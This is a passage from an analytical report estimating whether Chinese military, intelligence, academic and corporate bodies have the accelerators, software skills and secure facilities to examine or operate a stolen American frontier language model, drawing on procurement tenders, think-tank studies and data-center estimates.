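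Jiangnan looks the best prepared of the force's known institutes to run a large model. Its engineers have experience spreading calculations over thousands of processors, which is also a central problem in serving a large model. But a supercomputer built for scientific simulation may not run language models well, because simulations usually need very precise arithmetic, often 64 bits per number, while language models work well with 16 bits or fewer and depend heavily on fast memory. The institute's repeated attempts to buy American AI chips suggest that its own machines did not meet all its needs.

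Some of those attempts failed. The United States had put Jiangnan on a trade blacklist in 2019 for developing supercomputers for the military, and the institute appeared to have more trouble getting chips after the wider export controls of 2022 and 2023. Some of its tenders ended without a purchase, and it had to relist them in another form. Costello says the military as a whole took about a year to adapt, partly by lowering its technical requirements and partly by using less conspicuous suppliers.

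The failed tenders show that money and official status did not guarantee Jiangnan the chips it wanted, but they do not reveal how many it already had. The institute could have bought A100s before the ban and may have received others through suppliers that never appeared in a public notice.

### What the orders could run

The requests that give a quantity are mostly for a few nodes at most. Whether that is enough for a stolen model depends first on memory. DeepSeek released R1's weights at about one byte each:

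671 billion parameters × 1 byte = 0.67 terabytes

Eight of the smaller, 96 GB H20s have 0.77 terabytes of memory in total, which is just enough for R1. V4-Pro does not fit, because its weights take up slightly more than 0.8 terabytes even at 4 bits. The units that ordered H20s were buying them for R1, the best Chinese model of early 2025. If they received the 96 GB version, they would already need more hardware to run V4-Pro, the best Chinese model of 2026.

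The table compares three requests with the memory that larger models need. It assumes that each password-cracking server had eight A100s, all of the larger 80 GB version.

| Request | Accelerators | Total memory | Room for V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) | Room for a 3-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20s for DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 0.77 or 1.13 TB | Only with the 141 GB chips | No |
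| H100s for radar and infrared research | 16 | 1.28 TB | Yes | No |
| A100 servers for password cracking | 32 | 2.56 TB | Yes | Perhaps |

The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s needed far fewer to run its two models, whose weights take up about 0.2 terabytes at 16 bits and would fit on three chips. Full fine-tuning of the larger model would need about 1.1 terabytes, close to the combined memory of all sixteen chips. The laboratory may have planned to train the model on its own measurements, or it may have wanted several researchers to be able to work at once.

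If the suppliers delivered these orders, at least two of the buyers could load a model the size of V4-Pro and examine it. The A100 is an old chip without circuits for the 8-bit and 4-bit number formats that DeepSeek uses, so engineers would need kernels that convert the weights while the model runs. That would slow the model down, but a few specialists who only want to test it could wait.

Serving 500 analysts daily takes about 48 H20s, six times the eight specified in the requests for R1. The 32 A100s might serve a smaller unit, especially if its analysts kept their conversations short. Running 10,000 agents takes an estimated 3,200 H20s, 400 times the number in those requests.

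Contract prices also suggest that orders were small. The Wire China found that the average contract between a military-linked or blacklisted buyer and one of Nvidia's Chinese partners was worth about 1.7 million yuan, or $250,000. In October 2026, a military-linked university paid about 437,000 yuan for each of two H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). At that price, an average contract would buy about four H200s, or half of an eight-chip node. This is a rough estimate, because some contracts included no Nvidia chips and older chips cost less.

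Forty-eight H200s would cost about 21 million yuan ($3.1 million), twelve times the average contract. Running the 10,000 agents would cost more. An H200 has nearly seven times the H20's peak speed at the arithmetic needed for reading. If it kept that advantage in practice, about 1,000 H200s could run the agents, at a cost of around 440 million yuan. The largest contract that WireScreen documents, for a military university's cluster, was worth 396 million yuan. So the PLA can spend on this scale, but it would struggle to get 1,000 banned chips through small middlemen.

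The total number of chips in the PLA matters less than the number in one place. If each of the 540 records in which WireScreen found a particular chip model had led to a separate delivery of eight chips, the PLA would have received about 4,300 chips over seven years. This figure is only an illustration, because many tenders failed and some orders were much larger. A unit with eight of those chips would gain little from the rest, because the chips that run one copy of an AI model exchange data for every token, and servers in Nanjing and Guangdong could not share the work at a useful speed. Collecting the chips in one building would mean taking them from units that already use them.

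### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia argues that the quantities are too small to matter. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, far more than any PLA tender has sought. He suggested that the military must rely at least partly on Chinese chips.

A thief doesn't have to train the model and may have only a few hundred users, so its needs shouldn't be compared with the hundred thousand chips a company might use to train a frontier model or serve millions of customers. The orders in the tenders are still small for heavy use, but a single order for sixteen H100s is enough to examine a large model.

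Nvidia also told Business Insider that restricted products would be useless to a military without the company's support, software and maintenance. This is more convincing for a large cluster than for a few servers. Failures are frequent among thousands of chips, and a shell company is unlikely to stock spares. But a small unit can keep one server in reserve, and LMSYS's work on H20s shows that engineers can do a lot with free software.

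CSET disputes a claim by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips for security reasons. It points out that the PLA kept requesting them, including in 2025. But CSET acknowledges that it cannot tell from its documents how widely the PLA uses American chips, and it found that many requests required domestic technology. Nvidia could therefore be right that American chips are a small part of what the PLA has, even though the PLA clearly wants more of them.

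American government bodies disagree with Nvidia. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China says the Chinese military still relies on American AI chips, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. In November 2026, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trailed the best American products and that China was trying to evade export controls, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). The commission called China's shortage of computing power "considerable" and blamed it mainly on those controls, according to 吳's *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (2026) in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk.

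The commission cites military requests from 2019 to 2025, the same years WireScreen covered, so its judgment may not be independent evidence. That judgment also concerns the quality of Chinese chips and the country's total supply. A unit that wants to run one model for 500 people can make up for slower chips by using more of them, as long as someone has adapted the software.

### Huawei chips in military hands

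Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown Foundation analyst, reviewed several hundred PLA tenders from six months of 2025 and found that the military was increasingly using contractors who claimed to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. Reuters could not confirm this trend, but its own investigation, carried by NDTV as *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, found that bodies linked to the PLA were seeking and using Huawei chips.

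Patent applications give a rough idea of the balance between Nvidia and Huawei, at least in research. Over two years, Reuters counted 35 applications from military-linked academics that mentioned Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Researchers could have done the work on A100s bought before the ban, so the count probably understates how far newer purchases have moved toward Huawei. It also doesn't measure how many chips the researchers used, because an application based on one chip counts the same as one based on a thousand.

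Rizzo says China has millions of domestic chips to spare. The New York Times cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei will make millions of chips in 2026, but demand for the best ones is very high. DeepSeek reportedly wants 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DTs for a data center. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says memory shortages could limit production of that chip to the low hundreds of thousands this year. Huawei might need more than a year to fill DeepSeek's order.

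China therefore does not seem to have many of its best chips to spare, but the PLA would need only a small share of them. Loading V4-Pro takes sixteen 128 GB Ascend chips, and vLLM's settings imply that running 10,000 agents would take about 2,500. That is about 1% or 2% of a year's production of the 950DT, and the government could put a military order ahead of commercial ones.

Huawei chips are the main reason to be cautious about estimates based on Nvidia tenders. A Cyberspace Force unit with one known server of A100s might also have a room full of Huawei's Ascend chips. If it does, it could have more than enough hardware for daily service, and the difficulty of adapting the stolen model to Huawei's software would matter more than the number of chips. The available tenders and patents show that the PLA uses Ascend chips, but not how many any unit has.

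Nvidia's chips may also become harder to get. According to 吳, the company announced in November 2026 that it would stop shipping its licensed Hopper data-center chips to China. The Hopper generation includes the H100, H200 and H20. PLA units were never supposed to receive these chips, but fewer legal shipments to Chinese companies would leave fewer for middlemen to resell.

### The MSS and the police

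None of this evidence includes a figure for the MSS, which could buy through other government channels, in secret, or through a company whose name an outside analyst wouldn't recognize.

The PLA's small orders for accelerators don't show that the MSS owns few of them. American indictments have linked some hacking campaigns to provincial branches of the MSS, such as the one in Hainan. A provincial office might have only a server or two, but the ministry could also run a central data center for all its provincial offices. An office with one modern node could examine a model the size of V4-Pro by itself. With access to a few dozen spare chips in a central data center, it could put the model into daily service without going outside the ministry.

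The police, who are under the separate Ministry of Public Security, are also hard to assess. The Taipei Times (2025) gives the title of Jamestown's report as *DeepSeek use in PRC military and public security systems*, so Jamestown considered police use of language models as well. Probasco and colleagues note that most large Chinese cities have face-recognition camera networks. These networks must take a great deal of computing, but even a large one need not include a single node that could load a stolen model, because face-recognition models are tiny next to a frontier language model and can run on cheap chips with little memory, even inside the camera.

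A lack of money is unlikely to stop either ministry. China has spent more on internal security than on defense for several years, according to Probasco and colleagues.

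## Military universities and state laboratories

A hacking unit that lacks chips or engineers could turn to China's military universities and state laboratories before going to a company. These institutions run large computers, and some of their researchers have years of experience with language models. To operate a stolen model, an institution would need accelerators under its own control, experience with models of a similar size, and the right staff. It would also need close enough ties to the military or the security services for them to trust it with the secret. Peng Cheng Lab comes closest to meeting all of these requirements, although it is formally a civilian institute.

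### The National University of Defense Technology

NUDT is the easiest of these institutions to trust, because it belongs to the PLA. If the Cyberspace Force gave it a stolen model, the secret would stay within the armed forces.

Engineers at China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) have unusually relevant experience. They built Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016. When the United States stopped Intel from supplying more chips for it in 2015, NUDT designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and installed more than 35,000 in an upgraded version, Tianhe-2A. A new chip needs compilers and kernels, so NUDT must have people who can write software for hardware that nobody else uses. Moving a stolen model to unfamiliar chips takes similar skills.

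NUDT's published work on language models is much smaller in scale. In 2022, a group there introduced Merak, a program that divides the training of a language model among many chips, and tested it on models of up to 20 billion parameters using 64 graphics chips. The group clearly understood how to split up a large model, but V4-Pro has 80 times as many parameters as the largest model it tested. Newer or secret projects may have been bigger.

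The Tianhe machines are poorly suited to running language models. The table compares the Matrix-2000 with newer processors, including the one in LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen.

| Processor | Found in | Memory | Memory speed | Peak arithmetic speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-2000 | Tianhe-2A | 64 GB | 0.15 TB/s | 5 trillion operations/s (32-bit) |
| LX2 | LineShine | 32 GB fast, 256 GB slow | 4 TB/s (fast memory) | 241 trillion (16-bit) |
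| Nvidia H20 | Commercial servers | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 148 trillion (16-bit) |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei clusters | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | about 780 trillion (16-bit) |

How fast a model generates text depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and each Matrix-2000 accelerator in Tianhe-2A has about 4% of an H20's. Together, the machine's accelerators have about as much memory bandwidth as 1,350 H20s. That is enough for a lot of work in theory, but Tianhe-2A draws about 18 megawatts, while the H20s would need only around half a megawatt. Engineers would also have to write most of the serving software themselves.

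NUDT also has to share Tianhe-2A, which is in the national supercomputing center in Guangzhou. An earlier Tianhe is in a similar center in Tianjin, and both centers serve civilian researchers and companies. The US government blacklisted the two centers and NUDT in 2015 because it believed the Tianhe machines supported work on nuclear weapons. If that is right, civilian centers have handled secret military jobs before.

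LineShine is a better machine for language models. Its chief designer, Yutong Lu, worked on the Tianhe computers at NUDT before moving to civilian centers, but LineShine belongs to the national supercomputing center in Shenzhen. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes a machine with more than 22,000 nodes, each with two LX2 processors and no separate accelerators. An LX2 matches an H20's memory speed but has a third as much fast memory. With the same margin as vLLM's setup for Huawei's chips, V4-Pro would fill 63 LX2s, or 32 nodes.

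LineShine therefore has plenty of hardware for a stolen model, but the software would take work. Its libraries are compatible with PyTorch, the framework in which most models are written. But attention kernels written for the LX2 ran on average 13.6 times as fast as the best earlier code, which suggests a model moved over with little tuning would use only a small part of the machine's speed. Dongarra says the system reportedly supports AI inference, but gives no speeds for a large language model.

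The number of modern accelerators NUDT owns is not public. WireScreen found a 396-million-yuan contract for a military university's cluster. At the price another university paid in October 2026, that sum would buy about 900 H200s, though some of it must have gone to networking and storage. Half as many would still be far more than the daily-service example requires. If NUDT has a cluster like this, it could run a stolen model for the Cyberspace Force without any outside hardware.

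### What universities buy and borrow

Most universities' public purchases are tiny in comparison. According to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million). The average price was about 213,000 yuan, half the price of an H200 in the October purchase, so many of the chips were probably older or less powerful models.

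These purchases were spread across universities in at least six cities. Fifty-six good accelerators could serve 500 analysts with a model the size of V4-Pro if they were in one building. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to help operate a container terminal by remote control, in a tender that had not yet led to a contract. Two A800s can hold about a fifth of V4-Pro's weights, and gaming cards lack the fast links that a large model needs.

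Some of these institutions have links to the defense industry. Shanghai Maritime University, for example, has supplied a ship-design institute owned by a state arms manufacturer. But none of C4ADS's examples is a military university. The count is a minimum because sellers often include restricted chips in large orders for many kinds of equipment. It also leaves out Huawei's chips, anything the universities already owned, and computing time they rented or borrowed.

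Borrowing can give a university access to far more hardware than it could buy. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, which retrained V4-Pro on Huawei chips, apparently worked with the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology. The Harbin institute is one of seven Chinese universities with especially close ties to the defense industry, and the United States has blacklisted it since 2020. The blogger chinaresearchcollective writes in *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* that Huawei and a third Shenzhen institute also took part. The team used a single system of 384 Ascend 910C chips in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, about 2,000 kilometers from Shenzhen.

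A blog is a weak source for the exact roles of the four partners. If the blog's account is right, researchers at a defense-linked university have already helped retrain every weight of V4-Pro. They could do the same with a stolen model of a familiar design, but only with access to another machine like the one in Ulanqab. The V4-Pro project also depended on Huawei's engineers, so it doesn't show that a university could do the work alone.

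### Peng Cheng Lab

The Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up Peng Cheng Lab in 2018. Its second large computer, Cloud Brain II, was built with Huawei and had a planned speed of up to 1,000 petaflops, or a billion billion operations per second, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020). It used Huawei's Ascend chips long before American export controls gave most Chinese developers a reason to try them.

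The lab also has more experience with large models than most state bodies. In 2021, Huawei and Peng Cheng Lab introduced PanGu-α, a language model with up to 200 billion parameters that they trained on 2,048 Ascend chips. It used all its parameters for every token, about four times as many as V4-Pro does, because it was not a mixture of experts. Later that year, Baidu and the lab presented a model with 260 billion parameters, and in 2023 the lab announced its own 200-billion-parameter model, Peng Cheng Mind. The lab has also used Cloud Brain to run DeepSeek-R1 on Chinese chips, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)* by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China.

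The early models are small by today's standards, and in most of these projects a company supplied part of the expertise. PanGu-α ran on MindSpore, Huawei's framework for building and training models. The lab's staff know how to keep thousands of Ascend chips working on one model, but they may still need Huawei's engineers when a kernel fails. If so, giving the lab a stolen model might not keep the secret from companies.

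#### Cloud Brain III

In November 2023, the lab's director, Gao Wen, announced a much larger machine, Cloud Brain III. Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023) reported that it would use Ascend 910Cs and reach up to 16,000 petaflops. It is still under construction, but 10,000 petaflops went into trial operation in mid-October 2026, according to 睿思网's *鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026).

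If the lab kept to its plan and used 910Cs, 10,000 petaflops would take nearly 13,000 chips. That is only about an eighth of the computing power that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates for one of Huawei's own data centers, but it is far more than a stolen model needs. Even running the 10,000 agents would take roughly 2,500 Ascend chips, only a fifth of what the lab has installed.

The 14,000-petaflop Ascend 910C cluster that Shenzhen opened in March 2026 appears to be the city's rather than Peng Cheng Lab's, although some reports might give the impression that the lab has a second machine of this size. DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster* describes it without mentioning the lab. A weekly bulletin from a Chinese research center for industrial cybersecurity, citing a Shenzhen newspaper, says that the city funded and built the cluster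 and that it was complete in March. Cloud Brain III was still unfinished three months later, when the news agency Cailian Press reported that Peng Cheng Lab was leading the project and that the planned speed was 16,000 petaflops.

The two are therefore almost certainly different machines. The city may well let the lab use its cluster, but there is no good reason to count those chips as the lab's own.

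#### Ties to the military

Peng Cheng Lab also runs one of China's most advanced cyber ranges. MERICS reports that the PLA is believed to rehearse offensive operations there. Fang Binxing, the person behind the range, designed much of China's internet censorship system and has called for using AI to make cyberattacks more adaptable and harder to detect. The United States put the lab on its trade blacklist because it thought the lab's work was likely to support military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between China's civilian and military sectors.

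A cyber range may be as valuable as chips to a unit that wants to make a stolen model better at hacking, because it could supply scored tasks for reinforcement learning. Peng Cheng Lab has a cyber range, thousands of accelerators and people who have trained large models, a combination that no hacking unit is publicly known to have.

On the other hand, the lab is more open than a military unit. According to MERICS, its researchers wrote 556 AI papers with colleagues in Europe between 2017 and 2022 (the lab did not yet exist in 2017, which is presumably just when the search begins). The lab also helps set international technical standards. About 410 of its scientists work in fields that the government considers strategic, but most are probably not specialists in language models. A secret project would need a small, separate team, and its members might have to stop publishing, which would be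 noticeable.

### Zhejiang Lab and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Much less is public about Zhejiang Lab. Its director, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba's cloud business, so he knows how to build large computing services. The lab's best-known language model, GeoGPT, answers questions about geology and related sciences. The lab built versions of it by adapting open models from Meta and Alibaba with about 70 billion parameters. Adapting models of that size is far less demanding than running V4-Pro.

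In May 2025, Zhejiang Lab and a satellite company launched 12 satellites that can run AI models in orbit. The project shows that the lab can handle complicated hardware, but the model on board had only 8 billion parameters. It is unclear how many data-center accelerators the lab controls or how many of its staff have worked with models of more than a trillion parameters. The satellites could interest the PLA without the lab working for it. The lab is a plausible partner for running a stolen model mainly because of its state backing and its links to Alibaba.

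Shanghai AI Laboratory, another government-backed institute, has more of the right experience. It develops the InternLM family of language models and LMDeploy, a free serving engine. In 2025 it released Intern-S1, a scientific model based on an Alibaba model with 235 billion parameters, and in 2026 it released Intern-S1-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters. The laboratory therefore has both people who can adapt a large model and people who write serving software, the combination that a small PLA unit would find hardest to recruit. Its control of hardware and its relations with the security services are harder to judge. It might be more useful for lending a few engineers than for running the model.

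### Sharing a machine

An institution that owns its accelerators can leave a model running for months and decide who has access to it. Most of China's biggest public machines don't give users that control. Universities, companies and individuals can apply to use the largest, the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, through a national computing network. It had 60,000 accelerators in April 2026, when China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) reported its launch, and reached 100,000 in June, according to 智东西's *首个全国产十万卡AI超集群落地！对话中科曙光高级副总裁李斌* (2026).

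The Zhengzhou machine could technically run a stolen model. Li Bin, an executive at Sugon, which built it, told 中国证券报 (2026), a Chinese financial newspaper, that it already provides inference for more than 400 widely used models. Li said it could handle 5% to 10% of China's current demand for tokens if it did nothing else, but acknowledged that no large model could yet make good use of all 100,000 accelerators at once. That limit hardly matters to a thief, because the largest job involved might need a few thousand accelerators.

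Sugon has military customers too. The United States blacklisted the company in 2019, in the same decision that listed the Jiangnan Institute, and noted that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses of its computers. That makes it more plausible that the company would host a secret project, but it doesn't show that the PLA uses the machine in Zhengzhou.

The accelerators there are in heavy demand. 赵 (2026), in *需求爆炸”！2026世界人工智能大会传出重要信号*, writes that the machine was fully loaded in its first week and handles more than 150,000 jobs on an average day. The South Korean outlet Digital Today reported that customers had fully booked the first part of Shenzhen's city cluster and that nearly 50 organizations had signed up for the second. DIGITIMES Asia gives an overall utilization rate of 92%, which could mean that customers have reserved 92% of the capacity or that 92% of it is busy at a typical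 moment. If the figure measures reservations, a good deal of computing power could still be unused, because customers can leave reserved chips idle.

Even with 92% of the chips in use, there is room for a small project. DIGITIMES Asia puts the total at roughly 14,000 chips, but providing 14,000 petaflops at the 910C's usual speed would take nearly 18,000. The remaining 8% would therefore be 1,100 to 1,400 chips, enough to examine any model discussed so far or to serve 500 analysts, but only about half of what 10,000 agents would need. The government could get the rest by displacing other customers, but this would break agreements with companies and universities, which would want an explanation.

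The bigger difficulty with a shared machine is keeping a model running. Supercomputers normally put jobs in a queue and stop them after a set time. This works for simulations, which can save their results and continue later. A team that only wants to examine a stolen model could also work in sessions. But analysts who rely on a model can't queue whenever they need it, and every restart means loading terabytes of weights and rebuilding the KV caches. On LineShine, a single drug-discovery job occupied 20,480 of the roughly 22,000 nodes for 22.6 hours.

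Secrecy is also a problem on a shared machine. Its administrators can usually see what is running on it and copy files from its disks. They also need to investigate faults. The first part of Shenzhen's city cluster had a daily failure rate of 0.03%, according to DIGITIMES Asia. That is about one chip a day among 3,000 to 4,000, or four or five a day in the whole cluster. Any technician who handles those failures near the servers that hold the stolen weights must be cleared for the project.

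An operator can solve much of this by setting part of the machine aside. Huawei's larger systems connect 384 chips into one very fast unit, called a supernode, which could run a 10-trillion-parameter model with room to spare. If engineers disconnected a supernode from the rest of the cluster and gave it separate storage and cleared staff, it would in effect be a private fleet. Running 10,000 agents would take about seven supernodes, which would be harder to hide.

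Peng Cheng Lab is better placed than Zhengzhou to do this, because it leads the construction of Cloud Brain III and still has about 6,000 petaflops to add. It could reserve some of the new chips before any outside customer has a claim to them. The lab plans to make Cloud Brain III a core part of a national computing network, according to 睿思网, so it will have to share the machine. But withholding one supernode out of more than 50 would deprive other users of less than 2% of the finished system.

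A smaller institution could also order a private cloud, which runs only on machines reserved for that institution. The weekly bulletin mentions that China Electronics Cloud, part of a state-owned electronics group, won a contract to build one for an unnamed college, using only Chinese hardware and software. The company also signed a contract for a computing platform at an unnamed national laboratory. Neither notice indicates whether the work is military or how many accelerators it involves. An institution with a private cloud would control its own machines but still depend on a company to install and perhaps repair them.

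## Companies that own large clouds

A company that can build a private cloud for a laboratory could also run a stolen model on its own machines. China's biggest technology companies have many more accelerators than its state laboratories do, but an intelligence service might not trust these companies, and the companies might not want to run the model.

### Estimates of their computing power

No Chinese cloud company publishes a full count of its accelerators. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks the largest buyers worldwide but groups all Chinese companies together. The best figures for individual companies are Epoch's estimates for single sites, which rely on satellite images. The cooling units on a roof show how much heat a building can remove, and therefore how much power its servers can use. Epoch then works out which chips the owner could have bought in time to fill the building.

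Epoch gives the results in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, and Nvidia's H20 as 0.15.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate corresponds to about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects another building to open in late December 2026 and bring Horinger's total to 104,000 H100-equivalents.

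Even Horinger has far more compute than is needed just to run a stolen model. Running the 10,000 agents would take an estimated 2,500 Ascend chips, about 2.4% of the 910Cs there. Huawei also has a campus in Wuhu that Cottier and Bye think is probably at least as large.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers a site whose chips ByteDance may own and use, though Epoch marks this as speculative. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) covers a site that Alibaba owns. For the other companies, the available figures are an estimate of how many chips Baidu's chip business has sold, from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and the power capacity of data centers of all kinds, from Baxtel's trade directory *China Data Center Market*.

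| Company | Public figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 81,000 H100-equivalents | Chips operating at Horinger |
| ByteDance | 123,000 H100-equivalents | Chips at Bayin Ulanqab, if they belong to ByteDance |
| Alibaba | 32,000 H100-equivalents | Chips at Zhangbei |
| Baidu | 25,800 H100-equivalents | Chips sold to all buyers, including Baidu itself |
| Tencent | 407 megawatts | Data centers of all kinds |
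| China Telecom | 482 megawatts | Data centers of all kinds |

These figures aren't enough to rank the companies. Three cover a single site each, and the last two don't show how many accelerators a company has, because they cover ordinary data centers, which mostly store files and run websites.

Alibaba's figure also understates how useful its Zhangbei site could be for running a stolen model. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, 32,000 H100-equivalents are about 214,000 H20s. Although Zhangbei has 40% of Horinger's capacity in H100-equivalents, those H20s give it about two and a half times the total memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text. The 10,000 agents would need an estimated 3,200 H20s, or 1.5% of the site's chips.

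There are no good estimates for China Mobile and China Unicom, the other two big state-owned telecom operators, but all three are spending more on computing. Yicai Global's *China’s Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power* reports that one of them planned to spend more than 35% of its 2026 capital budget on computing. China is also reportedly preparing to invest about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years in a national network of AI data centers. Tomás writes in *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem* that the plan could give the state operators a more central role.

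### Private and public shares

ChinaTalk estimates China's total AI computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About a million of these are in other countries, where Chinese companies rent them or have them built. A thief could hardly put a stolen American model on those machines, some of which belong to American cloud companies. That leaves about 1.8 million in China. Half of that capacity comes from Chinese chips, and the rest is split almost evenly between legal imports and smuggled chips.

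The smuggled share is especially uncertain. ChinaTalk's median estimate is about 450,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives 660,000 through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody knows who owns most of these chips, so some could belong to state bodies.

No public source shows how China's computing is divided between companies and the state. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies owned about 80% of the world's AI supercomputing performance in 2025, up from less than 40% in 2019, while governments and universities owned about 15%. The study covered only 10% to 20% of all AI supercomputers. It also classed every company as private, so a China Telecom cluster would presumably count as private even though the state controls the company.

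The state's direct share of China's computing capacity appears small, judging by the known public machines. Shenzhen's city cluster and the part of Peng Cheng Lab's Cloud Brain III already in use have about 23,000 H100-equivalents in total. The 100,000 accelerators in Zhengzhou add perhaps 17,000, if they perform like the average chip from Hygon, an affiliate of the machine's builder, Sugon. The three machines have about half the capacity of Horinger and roughly 2% of China's total. There are many smaller public machines, and secret ones would not appear in any count, but companies almost certainly own most of China's accelerators.

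They probably own most of the legally imported Nvidia chips too. Quartz reports that the government has barred foreign AI chips from data centers that receive any state funding. It has also told leading technology companies to stop buying from Nvidia, but they still have the chips they bought earlier.

### Experience with very large models

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has more than a trillion parameters and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 has 2.4 trillion, and both companies serve these models to the public. Their engineers already handle peaks in demand, broken chips and faulty output on a larger scale than any secret unit would need.

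Experience with Huawei's chips has grown quickly. In 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, DeepSeek still generated most of its tokens on Western hardware, and its attempt to use Huawei chips had delayed training of its next model. By December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for V4.1-Flash, a much smaller model than V4-Pro.

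DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in a private meeting in July 2026 that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that this fleet could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro, counting input and output. The 10,000 agents would process about half a trillion tokens a day if they read 25 tokens for each one they wrote. That is roughly 10% to 16% of the fleet's capacity, or 1,600 to 2,600 chips, which is close to the earlier estimate of 2,500 from vLLM's settings. Both estimates are calculations rather than measurements, but they used different methods.

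Experience has also spread beyond the companies best known for AI. Meituan, mainly a food-delivery business, says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators without reverting to an earlier saved version. Cunningham found this technically plausible and estimated that the run would have taken about 33 days. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an Nvidia H800, so they were probably similar to Huawei's older 910B. The model is well below the frontier, but running another developer's model is easier than training one, and Meituan's engineers could probably do it.

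It is hard to know how many other companies have done this kind of work, because developers disclose little about their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found only one notable developer, Zhipu (now Z.ai), whose training documentation mentioned Ascend chips.

Alibaba's own Zhenwu chips give it an alternative to both Nvidia and Huawei. In April 2026, Alibaba and China Telecom opened a data center in Shaoguan, Guangdong, with 10,000 of these chips, and they expect it to grow to 100,000. Quartz reports that the chips can handle models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which are smaller than V4-Pro, let alone a larger American model. That may describe typical use rather than a hard limit. But few people outside Alibaba are likely to know how to write fast software for Zhenwu, so China Telecom would probably need Alibaba's engineers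 to get an unfamiliar model running on the cluster.

### Clouds without leading models, and models without clouds

Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu all have large clouds and develop strong models, although fewer outside developers build on Baidu's. A company like this could use its own staff and machines to do everything a thief might want, from loading the weights to months of reinforcement learning. It also has the strongest reason to study the stolen model for its own benefit, which an intelligence service may not want.

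Huawei, Tencent and the telecom operators have the machines but weaker models. Shan and Patel argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that Huawei, despite its Pangu models, has no frontier laboratory to prove what its chips can do, while DeepSeek has the models but can't buy enough computing. Huawei's lack of a frontier laboratory matters less for running a stolen model than for building one. The company writes the software that every model on its Ascend chips depends on, and it wants those chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). A stolen model with an unfamiliar design would be hard to run on Ascend, but Huawei's kernel engineers are better prepared to do it than anyone else's.

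Tencent has shown that a company can run another developer's model well without having the best model itself. In early 2025 it added DeepSeek-R1 to its chatbot and to search in WeChat, China's main messaging app. The telecom operators have demonstrated less ability, and MERICS doubts that they can compete in AI models unless they work with private companies. The operators could supply a building, power and chips for a stolen model, but would probably need outside engineers to adapt it.

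DeepSeek does not fit very well with American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies, although it and Moonshot are often grouped with those developers. DeepSeek's parent, the investment fund High-Flyer, bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before DeepSeek existed. It is unclear from the leaked remarks whether DeepSeek owns or rents the 16,000 Huawei chips. DeepSeek also plans its own data center, which Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* describes as gigawatt-scale.

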